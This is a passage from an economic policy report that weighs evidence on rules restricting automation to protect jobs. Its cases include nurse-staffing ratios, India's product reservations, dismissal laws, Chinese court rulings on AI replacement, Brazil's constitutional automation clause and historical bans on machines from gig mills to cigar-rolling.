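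Nurses' pay also rose. Barbara Mark, David Harless and Joanne Spetz compared metropolitan areas and found that real wages for registered nurses grew by up to 12 percentage points more in California than elsewhere between 2000 and 2006. Some of this may reflect a tight Californian labour market, but a rule that forces hospitals to compete for scarce workers should also raise pay. In a study of hospital accounts, Kristin Reiter and colleagues found that operating costs rose faster at Californian hospitals that had been staffed more thinly, and that operating margins fell at some of them.

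The findings on patients conflict, and the study design explains much of the conflict:

| Study | Design | Finding on patients |
|---|---|---|
| Aiken and colleagues, 2010 | Nurses and surgical patients in three states at one time | Matching California's ratios would mean 14 percent fewer surgical deaths in New Jersey and 11 percent fewer in Pennsylvania |
| Cook and colleagues, 2012 | Californian hospitals before and after, using how far each was from the ratio | No detectable effect on deaths after complications or on bedsores |
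| Mark and colleagues, 2013 | California against other states, before and after | Fewer deaths after complications in some hospitals, more infections in some, no change in two other measures |

The 2010 predictions assume that, apart from staffing, hospitals with more nurses differ from the rest only in ways the researchers could adjust for. The two later studies are better evidence of the law's effect because they follow the same hospitals before and after the law changed. They suggest a small benefit or none, although their measures are coarse and a hospital that moves from six patients per nurse to five may not change much.

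The best case for minimum nurse-to-patient ratios comes from Australia. Queensland introduced them in 27 public hospitals in 2016, and Matthew McHugh and colleagues compared these with 28 others. Deaths and readmissions fell, and patients went home sooner. The extra nurses, about 167 full-time posts, cost 33 million Australian dollars over two years, while shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved an estimated 69 million. If that holds up elsewhere, a well-chosen ratio saves more than it costs. But hospitals that keep such savings have a reason to hire more nurses without a law.

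Nurses are in demand almost everywhere, so most have a good outside option, in the terms of the toll-road example: they could find similar work without a ratio. A ratio therefore does little to prevent unemployment, and the case for it has to rest on benefits to patients. It also differs from a rule against automation, because no machine was about to take over the fifth patient's care in 2004. Experiments on whether a human check improves a machine's work are more relevant to rules against automation.

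Massachusetts voters rejected mandatory nurse-to-patient ratios in 2018 by about 70 percent to 30. The cost estimates differed as widely as the two for trains. A study commissioned by the nurses' union put the cost at no more than $47 million a year, while the state's Health Policy Commission estimated $676 million to $949 million, for 2,300 to 3,100 additional nurses. The two differed on how many nurses hospitals would have to add and how much wages would rise. The commission's estimate works out to about $300,000 per added nurse, more than twice what a nurse costs, largely because hospitals would have had to raise pay for the nurses they already employed. Those raises would have been a transfer from patients and insurers to nurses, so the loss to the state as a whole would have been much smaller than the cost to hospitals.

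### Choosing the baseline

The railroad agency and CMS both assumed that, without a rule, employers would keep staffing as they did at the time. Nursing homes were below the proposed minimum, so CMS counted almost every hour they had to add as a cost. Railroads already met the minimum, so the railroad agency counted no cost for keeping every conductor for ten years, even if railroads would otherwise have cut some of those jobs.

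Nearly all rules against replacing people with AI protect jobs that people still do when the rule passes, so the official cost at that point is close to zero. That estimate would understate the true cost by more each year as the software improved.

Suppose an industry employs 10,000 clerks at $50,000 each, software could do each clerk's work for $10,000, and a law requires the industry to keep all the clerks. The table gives the law's cost over ten years, without discounting, for four baselines.

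| What firms would have done without the law | Years of work preserved | Cost over ten years | Cost per job per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept all the clerks | 0 | $0 | none kept |
| Replaced 500 a year | 27,500 | $1.1 billion | $40,000 |
| Replaced 1,000 a year | 55,000 | $2.2 billion | $40,000 |
| Replaced all of them at once | 100,000 | $4 billion | $40,000 |

For the same law and software, the estimated total cost ranges from nothing to $4 billion, depending on how many workers firms would replace without the law. The cost per job preserved stays at $40,000, because assuming more replacement raises the total cost and the number of jobs preserved in the same proportion. An agency that cannot predict how fast firms will automate can still publish the cost per job and let readers apply their own forecasts. In practice the cost per job would vary somewhat, because firms first replace the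 workers who are easiest to replace, but it would vary much less than the total.

Advocates on either side can easily mix the rows. A sponsor who promises to protect 10,000 jobs at no cost combines the jobs from the last row with the cost from the first. An opponent who says that the law will cost $4 billion and that firms had no plans to replace anyone is also mixing rows.

Agencies can also replace the guess with evidence after the rule takes effect. The FRA will know how many large railroads apply for one-person crews and how many it turns down. Each refusal will identify a train that would have run with one person, so the agency can count the conductor's pay as a cost of the rule without relying on a forecast. The count could still be too low, because railroads that expect a refusal may never apply.

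## National studies of reserved industries and of laws against dismissal

Crew rules and nurse ratios each cover one occupation, but some governments have written rules broad enough to affect whole industries. India reserved hundreds of products for small firms with little machinery, and many countries make it expensive for almost any employer to dismiss staff. Studies of rules this broad can detect the loss of jobs that firms never create, which studies of one occupation tend to miss.

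### How India reserved products for small firms

The Indian government reserved 47 products for small firms in 1967 and had reserved more than 800 by the 1980s, including pickles, candles, shoes, toys, exercise books and padlocks. Small workshops employ more people per rupee of equipment than large factories do, so officials expected the policy to create jobs.

The rules defined a small firm by what its plant and machinery had cost. From 1999 the ceiling was 10 million rupees, then about $230,000. A larger firm could make a reserved product only if it exported at least half its output, or if it had made the product before the government reserved it, in which case it could not exceed its existing capacity. The rules set no minimum or maximum number of workers, whereas a human-share floor would require firms to hire.

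Owners avoided the ceiling by splitting one business into several, sometimes in relatives' names. Large companies bought goods from small workshops and sold them under their own brands, which the rules allowed. Production stayed out of large factories, so the policy continued to work, but running several workshops cost more than running one.

Imports were a bigger loophole. In 2001 India lifted its last import quotas on most consumer goods, so a foreign factory of any size could sell Indians the toys and padlocks that the reservations stopped large Indian firms from making. Similarly, a bookkeeping firm in the next state could undercut local firms required to have humans do a minimum share of the work. The Indian government was already removing products from the reserved list in batches. It removed most of them between 1997 and 2008, and the last 20, including pickles, in April 2015.

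### What happened when the reservations ended

Products left the list in batches that came years apart, and Martin, Nataraj and Harrison (2017), in *In With the Big, Out With the Small*, used the differences in timing to make a comparison like the one in Oregon. They also compared districts, since the end of the reservations should matter more where, say, 20 percent of factory workers made products due for release than where 5 percent did.

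Martin and colleagues report that employment and wages both grew faster in the more exposed districts, and they estimate that the releases raised employment by about 7 percent overall. They also ran a placebo test on products the government had not released, to check whether something else about these industries explained the result. Most of the growth came from large firms and new entrants. Many of the small producers that the policy had protected shrank, so some owners and workers lost out even though total employment rose. The cost per job kept, about $27,400 for Oregon's attendants, cannot be calculated for India because the reservations seem to have reduced employment.

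The 7 percent may be somewhat too high. Martin and colleagues' data run from 2000-01 to 2007-08 and cover only registered factories. Much of India's small-scale production happens in unregistered workshops, and a factory that takes customers from them adds jobs in the data even if total employment falls. Comparing districts also counts a firm's opening in one district instead of another as growth. Officials may also have started by releasing the products whose makers would suffer least. But together these problems would have to be large for reservation to have created many jobs.

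*The Reservation Laws in India and the Misallocation of Production Factors* (García-Santana and Pijoan-Mas, 2014) uses a model to estimate the output lost to the ceiling on machinery in reserved industries. People in the model differ in how well they can run a firm, and the best managers run the largest ones. Under the ceiling, a skilled manager can either run a small firm in a reserved industry or go into another industry. Many go into another industry, which reduces the loss. In the model, fitted to data on Indian plants in 2001, removing the ceiling raises output per worker by 6.8 percent in manufacturing and by 2 percent in the whole economy.

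That is a large gain from industries that produced only 12 percent of manufacturing value added and 3 percent of GDP, according to a 2011 draft by Pijoan-Mas and Garcia-Santana, *Small Scale Reservation Laws and the Misallocation of Talent*. Less than half of the 2 percent gain comes from better use of the people and machines that India already had, which would raise productivity by 0.75 percent. The rest comes from extra machinery, which has to be bought with savings, so Indians would not have been 2 percent better off at once. The draft's estimates were larger, at 9.8 percent and 3.2 percent, which suggests how much such figures depend on details of the model. A model of this type can measure lost output but not unemployment, because everyone in it either runs a firm or works as an employee.

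Less is known about the effects on customers. Pahurkar and Soundararajan (2026), in *When Protection Ends*, write that evidence is limited on the full effects of withdrawing such policies where products differ in quality. They use the same staggered releases to study prices, quality and variety.

The Indian figures do not apply directly to AI. India lost output mainly because shoes and toys are cheaper to make in large factories. A company required to staff its call centre with people can still grow, but it loses the savings from software. A cap on the value of the machinery a firm may own would also do little to limit AI, since a firm can rent the software by the month and own almost no machinery.

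### Cloth for handlooms

The Handlooms (Reservation of Articles for Production) Act of 1985 is closer to a sectoral ban, because it lets the government name kinds of cloth that only hand weavers, and not machines, may make. The first order named 22, including certain saris, towels, blankets and bed sheets. Owners of powerlooms, which are small mechanical looms, challenged the Act in court, and it had little force until the Supreme Court upheld it in 1993. In 1996 the government cut the list to 11.

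The Act provides for up to six months in prison or a fine of up to 5,000 rupees for each offending loom. But a finished powerloom sari can look very much like a handloom one, so an inspector has to catch the loom at work. That is hard because India has more than two million powerlooms, many of them in sheds beside the owner's house. The orders also define the reserved articles by fibre and pattern, so a powerloom owner can legally weave something similar from blended yarn. An earlier restriction was also hard to make work. From the 1950s the government stopped the big textile mills from adding looms, partly to protect hand weavers, and the small powerloom sheds took much of the market instead.

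India's handloom censuses counted about 6.5 million weavers and related workers in 1995-96, 4.3 million in 2009-10 and 3.5 million in 2019-20. The number might have fallen faster without the Act, but the Act covers the whole country, so there is no comparison group to check this against. In the last census, about two-thirds of weaving households earned less than 5,000 rupees a month, roughly $70. At that income, weaving reserved cloth probably didn't pay most weavers much more than other work would have, though older weavers in villages may have had no alternative.

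### Computers in Indian banks

Bank employees in India won limits on automation through union contracts, as American dockworkers did later. The government owned most of the banking system in the 1980s, and the unions bargained nationally. A 1983 agreement between the banks' association and the unions limited the number of machines for posting ledgers and confined larger computers mainly to head and regional offices. A second agreement in 1987 allowed more. The banks paid machine operators an extra allowance and promised that nobody would lose a job to the machines.

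Enforcing this was easy at first because the union had members in nearly every branch, and they would notice a new computer on its first day. The banks responded partly by renaming the equipment, reportedly calling ordinary small computers "advanced ledger posting machines" because the word "computer" alarmed the staff.

Competition weakened the limits more than evasion did. From 1994 new private banks opened with computers in every branch and no such union agreement. The state banks negotiated looser terms in 1993. In 1998 the Central Vigilance Commissioner, who fights corruption in public bodies, told them to computerise 70 percent of their business by January 2001 because handwritten ledgers made fraud hard to detect. In 2000 and 2001 about 100,000 employees, more than a tenth of the state banks' staff, left with voluntary retirement payments.

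The agreements delayed computers by perhaps a decade, and the workers they covered mostly kept their jobs until they were paid to leave, much like the American railroad firemen who received severance. The effect on customers is harder to establish. They waited longer for cash and cheques, but the state banks of the 1980s were slow for many reasons. The agreements also covered all of these banks at once, so there was no ordinary Indian bank without the limits to compare them with.

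### Why costly dismissal can favour machines

Laws against dismissal make it more expensive to dismiss workers but don't restrict the use of machines. In economic theory, the higher cost can protect people who have jobs and hurt people looking for one.

Suppose that dismissing a clerk costs an employer $20,000 in severance and legal fees. A machine would save $2,000 a year, but the clerk will retire in five years, so replacing the clerk now would save only $10,000, and the employer keeps the clerk. Now suppose the same employer has a vacancy and thinks there is an even chance of having to cut the post after five years. Hiring a person adds an expected dismissal cost of $10,000, or $2,000 a year, so a machine that costs $1,000 a year more than the wage is cheaper.

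Total employment rises if the law prevents more dismissals than hires, and falls if it prevents more hires than dismissals. Theory doesn't establish which will happen, and it doesn't fully establish the effect on machines either. Workers who are hard to dismiss can bargain for a bigger share of what new equipment earns, which gives the firm less reason to buy it. The firm also has less reason to buy a machine that would be profitable only if the firm could cut staff.

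### American states

American employers could traditionally dismiss people for any reason or none. From the 1970s, state courts recognised exceptions, at different times in different states. Under one, a worker can sue if the staff handbook or the company's past practice implied that it would dismiss people only for good cause. Another requires employers to act in good faith, so a firm may not, for example, fire a salesman just before his commission falls due.

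In *Does Employment Protection Reduce Productivity?* (2007), David Autor, William Kerr and Adriana Kugler used census records of individual plants to compare firms before and after state courts changed the rules on dismissal. They found that after the change firms hired and dismissed fewer people, and fewer new firms opened. Plants had more capital per worker, as the vacancy example would suggest, and lower total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour and capital. But employment also grew strongly, which is hard to reconcile with the other results. The economists called their findings suggestive but tentative.

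An earlier paper by Autor, John Donohue and Stewart Schwab found the opposite for jobs. It estimated that the implied-contract exception, which concerns handbooks, lowered state employment rates by 0.8 to 1.7 percent. On today's 160 million American workers, that would be 1.3 to 2.7 million jobs. A 1992 RAND study estimated a larger loss of 2 to 5 percent, while in 2000 Thomas Miles found no effect on employment. Because estimates for the same court rulings range from a large loss to strong growth, the safest reading is that the effect on total employment is smaller than the differences caused by the choice of method.

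There is also evidence against the finding about machines. John Bai, Douglas Fairhurst and Matthew Serfling found in *Employment Protection, Investment, and Firm Growth* (2020) that investment and sales growth fell at listed companies after courts adopted the exceptions. Both results can be true, because capital per worker can still rise if a firm cuts hiring more than investment, but together they give little support to the idea that firms rush to buy machines. Viral Acharya, Ramin Baghai and Krishnamurthy Subramanian (2014) found roughly 12 percent more patents after the good-faith exception. They argue that employees take more risks with new ideas when a failed project is less likely to get them fired.

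### Across countries

In *Employment Protection, Technology Choice, and Worker Allocation* (2016), Eric Bartelsman, Pieter Gautier and Joris de Wind used data on industries across Europe and the United States and found that risky, innovative industries were relatively smaller in countries with strict dismissal law. In their model, strict law makes risky projects less attractive because it costs firms more to dismiss workers when a project fails.

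In a simple version, a safe project earns $100,000 for certain, while a risky one earns $300,000 half the time and nothing the other half, or $150,000 on average. If the firm can dismiss staff freely after a failure, it picks the risky project. If dismissing them costs $120,000, the risky project's average falls to $90,000 and the firm picks the safe one. Bartelsman and colleagues were thinking of computing, which made some firms much more productive after 1995 and did little for others. They conclude that dismissal law can explain a considerable part of the productivity gap that opened between the United States and Europe. From 1995 to 2006, output per hour grew by about 2.3 percent a year in the United States and 1.5 percent in the older members of the European Union, which adds up to a gap of about 9 percent.

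Countries with strict dismissal law differ from the United States in many other ways, including taxes, market size and how easily new firms raise money. Comparing industries within each country controls for only some of these differences. But if companies avoid experiments because they fear being stuck with the staff of failed ones, this effect matters more for AI than for most technology, because firms are still very unsure which uses of AI will work.

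Studies of robots show a similar pattern. Silvio Traverso, Massimiliano Vatiero and Enrico Zaninotto compared 19 Western countries between 2006 and 2016 and found fewer industrial robots where dismissal law was stricter. This is a correlation, but if costly dismissal made firms prefer machines, one would expect more robots in those countries. Unions that want to slow automation and people worried about growth could both cite this finding to support their positions.

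Since 1976, larger firms in India have needed government permission to lay people off. Indian states could also amend the national law on labour disputes, and Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess (2004) sorted these amendments into those that favoured workers and those that favoured employers. They estimated that without its pro-worker amendments, West Bengal would have had 24 percent more output and 23 percent more employment in registered factories in 1990. Aditya Bhattacharjea objected that they had treated minor procedural changes as major ones. The result also weakens when the analysis allows each state its own growth trend. In November 2025 India raised the threshold for requiring permission for layoffs from 100 workers to 300.

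### China's rulings on replacement by AI

China has no law against replacing people with AI. Its courts have applied the Labor Contract Law of 2008 to such cases (text in China Justice Observer, 2012). Article 40 lets an employer end a contract, with 30 days' notice or a month's pay, if the "objective conditions" behind it have changed so much that it can no longer be carried out and the two sides have failed to agree on new terms. Companies that dismissed people because of AI relied on this article.

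The leading Beijing case concerned Liu, who had collected map data by hand since July 2009. His company switched to automated collection in early 2024, closed his department and dismissed him that December. An arbitration panel and two courts ruled for Liu, according to L&E Global's *Replacing Employees with AI is an Operational Decision, not Force Majeure* (2026), a note by an alliance of employment lawyers. A relocation or a change in the law can count as an objective change because the company cannot foresee or resist it, but adopting AI is the company's choice, and new technology is an ordinary business risk that it should have foreseen. The employer also failed to show that it had tried to agree new terms with Liu, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026).

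In Hangzhou, a quality supervisor named Zhou earned 25,000 yuan a month (about $3,640) checking the output of AI models until the models took over the work. His employer offered him a lower post at 15,000 yuan and dismissed him when he refused. In April 2026 the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court held that an offer with a 40 percent pay cut was not reasonable, according to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026). The company had offered 311,695 yuan in compensation, more than four times the ordinary severance for someone with under three years' service. Either Zhou's pay included much more than the monthly salary or the published figures are wrong.

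The government designated this ruling a model for later cases, and it was the third such ruling officials had publicised, according to The Star's *Fired over AI, vindicated by court* (2026). Zhou's lawyer expects more workers to sue as a result. In June a court in Guangzhou published a fourth case, about a graphic designer named Wei. "Employers cannot shift the risks associated with normal technological updates onto employees," the judge wrote, quoted in Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026).

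The reports on these cases do not describe any worker returning to the job. Under Article 48 of the China Justice Observer text, a worker may demand reinstatement, but if the contract can no longer be performed, the employer pays compensation instead. The compensation is twice the ordinary severance of one month's pay for each year of service. Wei's company had already paid 41,000 yuan and had to add 35,000. If the first sum was about four months' pay, the second was about three and a half. In that case, a company whose software costs a third of the designer's wage would save the additional 35,000 yuan in a little over five months.

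The penalty rises with the worker's length of service. Liu had worked for his company for almost fifteen and a half years, so ordinary severance would be 15.5 months' pay and the doubled amount 31 months' pay, unless his salary was high enough for the legal cap to apply. This directs money towards experienced workers, who most need help in Beraja and Zorzi's model. It also gives companies a reason to avoid building up long-serving staff.

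Employers still have lawful ways to replace people. They can agree on terms of departure with the worker. They can also let a fixed-term contract run out and pay ordinary severance, although after two such contracts the worker is generally entitled to an open-ended one. Article 41 also allows mass layoffs, defined as cuts of at least 20 people or a tenth of staff, after "a major technological updating". The employer must first try to change the contracts, consult the union or staff 30 days ahead and report its plan to the labour authorities. A company that may not dismiss one designer because of AI may therefore be able to dismiss 20. It must give priority to keeping people with long or open-ended contracts and those who are their family's only earner. If it hires again within six months, it must offer the jobs to laid-off workers first.

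Eli Friedman, who studies Chinese labour at Cornell University, said in the Michigan Public story that the state lacks the capacity and the interest to enforce its labour law rigorously. Suing also takes time. Liu's and Zhou's employers each contested the award through two courts. Nearly one in six Chinese aged 16 to 24 could not find work in June 2026. If dismissal costs discourage hiring, these young people lose out, and they cannot sue because no employer has hired them yet.

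### China's October guidelines

On 23 October 2026 the Chinese government published guidelines that go beyond severance. They set out 18 tasks in six areas, from training to monitoring employment risks, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026). Zhang and Fan (2026) report in *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses* that officials are to assess the risk to jobs before approving AI projects with a large impact. The guidelines only encourage companies to warn affected employees in advance.

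Under China's guidelines, AI should go first to work that is dangerous or short of workers, while officials manage the "scope, pace, and intensity" of its use in labour-intensive industries, according to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026). This is closer than any American bill to the policy that follows from models of slow adjustment, since it would delay automation where many workers would have to change jobs at once and leave it unrestricted elsewhere. But the published summaries give no numbers, and an official could use the same words to stop a project or to approve it.

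Officials also have strong reasons to approve projects with little scrutiny. More than 30 percent of China's larger manufacturers had adopted AI by the end of 2025, according to Xinhua, and the government wants many more to do so. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, told reporters for the story in The Star that the deeper tension is between pushing for adoption and wanting it not to affect any jobs. The tension will be greatest for local governments that compete for investment, because a factory in their district may displace workers who live in another.

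### Brazil's constitutional promise

Brazil's 1988 constitution lists among workers' rights "protection against automation, as provided by law", but for decades no general law provided it. In 2022 the prosecutor-general asked the Supreme Court (Supremo Tribunal Federal) to declare that Congress had violated the constitution by not passing one. He cited a 2017 study that estimated up to half of Brazilian jobs were at risk from automation, and argued that the clause also covers workers' health and safety around machines.

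Congress replied that it had not been idle, and its two chambers cited 19 bills on the subject, the earliest from 1988. The Senate added that it is hard to write one rule for so many occupations while the technology changes so fast. In his vote in the Supremo Tribunal Federal's *ADO 73 / DF*, Justice Luís Roberto Barroso answered that the clause imposes a duty to legislate and that almost 35 years had passed without a law.

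In October 2025, the Supremo Tribunal Federal ruled unanimously in *Ação Direta de Inconstitucionalidade por Omissão 73* that the omission was unconstitutional and gave Congress 24 months to act, until around October 2027. The court acknowledged that the clause may look obsolete but held that it binds Congress until it is repealed.

The judgment also narrows what Congress is likely to do. The constitution protects free enterprise and requires the state to encourage technology, so the court held that protection against automation cannot mean limits on technological progress. The court mentioned training and stronger support for the unemployed as possible responses, and workers will probably get these rather than a guarantee of keeping a particular job.

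A deadline from this court does not guarantee a law. In December 2023 it gave Congress 18 months to legislate on paternity leave, which the same article of the constitution also promises, but Congress had passed no statute when the time ran out in 2025. The court had said it would set the length of the leave itself if Congress failed. The operative part of the automation ruling contains no such fallback, and one is hard to imagine, since a court would struggle to design a retraining programme.

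Brazil already has one strict rule of this kind. A federal law of January 2000 bans self-service fuel pumps nationwide, as New Jersey does on a much smaller scale, and keeps several hundred thousand attendants at work. Its supporters in Congress openly wanted to protect those jobs. The court did not have to decide whether such a ban is compatible with its new reading of the constitution, and a fuel company that wants to install card-operated pumps now has an argument it lacked before October 2025.

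## The historical record of bans on machines

Governments were restricting machines to protect hand workers four centuries before India reserved products such as pickles and padlocks for small firms. Surviving statutes, petitions, court papers and permit files can show who asked for a ban, what reasons they gave, whether anyone enforced it and how long it lasted. If a ruler repeated a ban after thirty years, people had usually ignored the first one.

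These papers can't show how many jobs a ban kept. Measuring that requires a comparison like Melo's between Oregon counties, and for most of the older cases nobody collected figures on both sides of a border. The best substitute is a comparison with a neighbouring town that allowed the machine, though the towns usually differed in other ways.

Officials also wrote most of the records. One German clerk reported that workers had broken open crates of new machinery in a factory yard and thrown the machines into the water, and he worried about how much the workers were drinking in taverns afterwards. A history of machine-breaking from the publisher Schmetterling Verlag blames such sources for the long-held view that machine-breakers were irrational brawlers. Later writers have also embellished some of the best stories.

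### England's ban on gig mills

A gig mill raised the nap, or fuzz, on woollen cloth by running the cloth over a turning drum set with teasels, the spiny heads of a thistle-like plant. Without the mill, workers called shearmen or croppers raised the nap by hand before trimming the cloth smooth. British History Online's *House of Lords Journal Volume 1* lists an act "for the putting down of Gigg-Mills" among those of the session that ended on 15 April 1552. Older books give 1551, because the English year then began on 25 March.

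The peers passed the bill unanimously on 5 March, according to British History Online's *Journal of the House of Lords*. Lords did sometimes record dissent, as the Earl of Sussex did that same day on a bill about when people could buy and sell wool. The journal doesn't list the promoters of the bill on mills. The act's stated reason was that the mills spoiled the cloth, and supporters of laws requiring human workers still make similar arguments about quality.

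Enforcement was weak. Charles I had to issue a fresh proclamation against the mills in 1633, and by the eighteenth century clothiers in Gloucestershire ran them openly, arguing that the old act covered a different machine.

### William Lee and the queen

William Lee, a Nottinghamshire clergyman by most accounts, invented a frame for knitting stockings in 1589. In the familiar story, Elizabeth I refused him a patent, saying the machine would make beggars of her poor knitters. *Why Nations Fail* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2012) and *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) both retell it. But the queen's reply comes from histories of the trade printed more than two centuries later, so it is best read as legend.

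Even if the story is true, refusing Lee a patent denied him a monopoly but did not ban the frame, which anybody could still legally build. Lee later took his machines to Rouen with French support and died in France, and some of his workmen brought the trade back to London. By 1657 the trade had its own chartered company. In 1696 Parliament banned the export of frames to stop foreigners from getting them. About 25,000 to 30,000 frames were at work in Britain by 1812.

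### The ribbon loom

No machine before the nineteenth century was banned more often than the ribbon loom, or ribbon mill, which let one person weave a dozen or more ribbons at once. The story that the city council of Danzig had the loom's inventor secretly killed around 1580 rests on hearsay, which an Italian writer printed about fifty years later and Karl Marx repeated in *Capital*.

Ribbon weavers in Leiden rioted against the ribbon loom, and the Dutch authorities restricted it by several decrees before allowing it under conditions in 1661. Cologne banned it in 1676. At the urging of guilds, Emperor Leopold I banned it throughout the Holy Roman Empire in 1685, and Charles VI renewed the order in 1719. The emperors had few officials of their own to inspect workshops, so each prince and city enforced the order as it chose.

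Basel lay outside the empire and did not ban the loom. Its weavers reconstructed one from Haarlem around 1670, which gave them an edge over their French competitors, according to the Historisches Museum Basel. By the 1780s, cottage weavers in the countryside were working more than 2,000 looms. The trade also needed silk dyes, and Basel's dye-making later grew into its chemical industry. The loom therefore created work for thousands of people, but in Swiss villages rather than in the German towns whose weavers had asked for protection.

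A Prussian *Edict* of 18 July 1749, issued under Frederick II, allowed makers of ribbon and braid to set up mills of the kind usual in Switzerland alongside their ordinary looms. It also ordered that journeymen and apprentices who worked on the mills keep their standing in the guild, and abolished the contrary custom as an abuse. That clause shows that guilds could enforce the restriction without inspectors, because their members would refuse to work beside anyone who had used the machine. Saxony did not lift its restriction until 1765.

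### The repeal of 1809 and the Luddites

The gig-mill act survived for 257 years because few people tried to use it. English shearmen tried to revive it after 1800, when clothiers in Wiltshire began to bring in gig mills. Some shearmen burned mills, and a nineteen-year-old, Thomas Helliker, was hanged for it in 1803. Others hired lawyers and prepared prosecutions under the old statutes. Their employers asked Parliament for relief, and it suspended the statutes in 1803, renewed the suspension every year and repealed them in 1809.

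According to the croppers' petition of 1817, quoted in E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), the number of gig mills in Yorkshire had risen from 5 to 72 since 1806, and the number of machine-driven shears from 100 to 1,462. Of 3,378 croppers, 1,170 had no work and 1,445 had only some. The petitioners had good reason to exaggerate, and trade was also bad after the Napoleonic wars. But the hand trade had almost disappeared within a generation, so they must have been broadly right that it was declining.

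Some of these croppers joined the Luddites of 1811 to 1816, who signed threats in the name of an invented leader, Ned Ludd. In Yorkshire, the Luddites attacked mills that used the finishing machines. The movement had started among Nottinghamshire's stocking knitters, who had worked on frames for generations and had a different complaint. They broke the frames of employers who cut piece rates, hired people without an apprenticeship or made cheap stockings out of wide knitted cloth. The Luddites' reputation as enemies of machinery is therefore only partly accurate.

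In 1812 the knitters' leader, Gravener Henson, also promoted a bill to regulate these practices, which passed the Commons but failed in the Lords. Earlier that year Parliament had made breaking a stocking frame punishable by death. The government sent some 12,000 troops to the disturbed counties, and the authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813 after trials before a special court.

### A man in front of the engine

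Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 required three people for each steam engine on the roads, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. It also cut the speed limits set in 1861, from 10 miles an hour to 4 in the country and from 5 to 2 in towns. Popular accounts blame railway and stagecoach companies, which stood to gain from the law. Parliament's stated concerns were frightened horses and damaged roads, rather than keeping people in work.

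In 1878 Parliament dropped the flag and cut the distance the person on foot had to keep ahead of the vehicle to 20 yards. The law required that person until 1896, when a new act exempted light vehicles and raised their speed limit to 14 miles an hour. The old law was still being enforced that January, when a constable on a bicycle caught Walter Arnold driving a car at 8 miles an hour through a Kent village. One of the charges was having too few people in charge of the car.

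Many writers blame the act for Britain's late start in car-making, when French and German firms led. Practical petrol cars only went on sale in the late 1880s, so the law can have delayed the British industry by a decade at most. By the 1930s Britain was making more cars than France. Stopping people from using a new technology can clearly make a country lose its lead, but this law does not seem to have kept Britain from building a car industry.

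### German cigars after 1933

The clearest case of limiting machines to save jobs comes from Nazi Germany. In 1929 one stretch of Baden alone had 263 tobacco factories with about 13,000 workers, according to *Station*, an audio guide from the Oberrheinisches Tabakmuseum in the area. By the early 1930s Swedish and Dutch firms were exporting machines that replaced cigar rollers. A law of 15 July 1933 stopped the machines. The museum says the priority was saving jobs, especially given the propaganda value.

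The cigar law fit poorly with the regime's other policies. Nine in ten tobacco workers in Baden were women, and the same government was lending money to newly married couples on condition that the wife gave up her job. It also gave firms tax relief for buying machines. *Die Wirtschaftsgesetzgebung seit 1933* (1936), an admiring survey by the Institut für Konjunkturforschung in Berlin, puts unemployment at 7 million at the start of 1933 and 1.7 million in the autumn of 1935, when some skilled workers were already scarce. Unemployment, the main reason for the law, had mostly gone within three years, but the law stayed in force for more than twenty.

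District authorities in Westphalia were still handling permits for tobacco-rolling machines under the 1933 law in the 1950s, as archive files listed in the Deutsche Digitale Bibliothek's *Zigarrenfabrik Arnold André in Bünde* and *Zigarillofabrik Flachmann in Dünne-Bünde* indicate. Upper Rhine factories, many with only 10 or 20 workers, still made cigars almost entirely by hand, according to the collections database museum-digital.

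The German cigar trade then collapsed. The association of cigar makers in Upper Baden had 77 producing members in 1955, and within two years 58 of them had taken government money to close. The remaining firms had to start with second-hand machines from other European countries and were short of skilled workers. The museum blames the ban for leaving German firms unable to compete.

That is only part of the explanation. *Das Tabakgewerbe einschl. des Tabakhandels im II. Rechnungshalbjahr 1953* (1955), a report by the West German statistics office (Statistisches Bundesamt), counted 1,969 working tobacco plants, down from 2,912 in 1949. It attributed the latest closures, mostly of small cigar firms, to weak cigar sales, the growing strength of big brands and more expensive German tobacco. Smokers were also moving to cigarettes. In the United States, where no law stopped the machines, the cigar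 industry lost roughly half its workers between the early 1920s and the mid-1930s.

The ban probably delayed these job losses more than it prevented them. The closure money went to the owners, but the delay may have unintentionally helped the workers. West German unemployment fell from about 11 percent in 1950 to under 4 percent in 1957, and a cigar roller dismissed then had far better prospects than one dismissed in 1933.

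### American codes that limited machine hours

The National Industrial Recovery Act of June 1933 let American industries write "codes of fair competition", which became law when the president approved them. Many codes limited how long firms could run their machines or restricted them from installing more. The first, for cotton textiles, limited each mill to two shifts of 40 hours a week, though some southern mills had been running two shifts of 55 hours.

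The mill owners' association had asked for the limit on everyone's machines because cotton goods were selling below cost and the limit would raise prices. Union leaders supported shorter hours because they hoped the work would be spread over more people. This did happen where a one-shift mill added a second shift to fill orders that its rivals could no longer take.

But a limit on machine hours also limits the operator's hours. When the authorities cut the cotton mills' running time by a quarter for the summer of 1934, a worker on 40 hours dropped to 30, and the southern minimum wage of $12 a week fell to $9. The codes also did little to stop the "stretch-out", in which each weaver had to tend more looms. About 400,000 textile workers struck that September, partly over this. A minimum staffing rule would have dealt with that complaint directly. The Supreme Court struck down the code system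 in May 1935, after less than two years, too soon to show how it would have affected investment.

### Who held power

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian at Northwestern University, argues in *The Lever of Riches* (1990) that new techniques always create losers, who turn to politics because they have lost in the market. Whether they succeed depends on who governs. He argues that Britain industrialised first partly because its governments usually sided with the innovators, as they did in 1809 and 1812.

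Frey's *The Technology Trap* (2019) argues that before the eighteenth century, rulers often blocked machines because they had little to gain from them and much to fear from jobless crowds. Later, merchants and manufacturers gained influence in Parliament, and competition between states made it dangerous to fall behind. Frey suggests that people who lose out to AI could now block it because, unlike the croppers, they can vote.

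There are good objections to Frey's view. Robert Allen, in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009), explains the same history mainly by prices. British wages were high and coal was cheap, so machines became profitable there sooner than elsewhere. Stephan Epstein argued in 1998 that guilds often spread new techniques, because apprentices and travelling journeymen carried them from town to town, which makes the idea that guilds always fought machines something of a caricature. Without the Lee story, and given how loosely the 1552 act was enforced, the early English evidence for Frey's view is also weaker than it looks.

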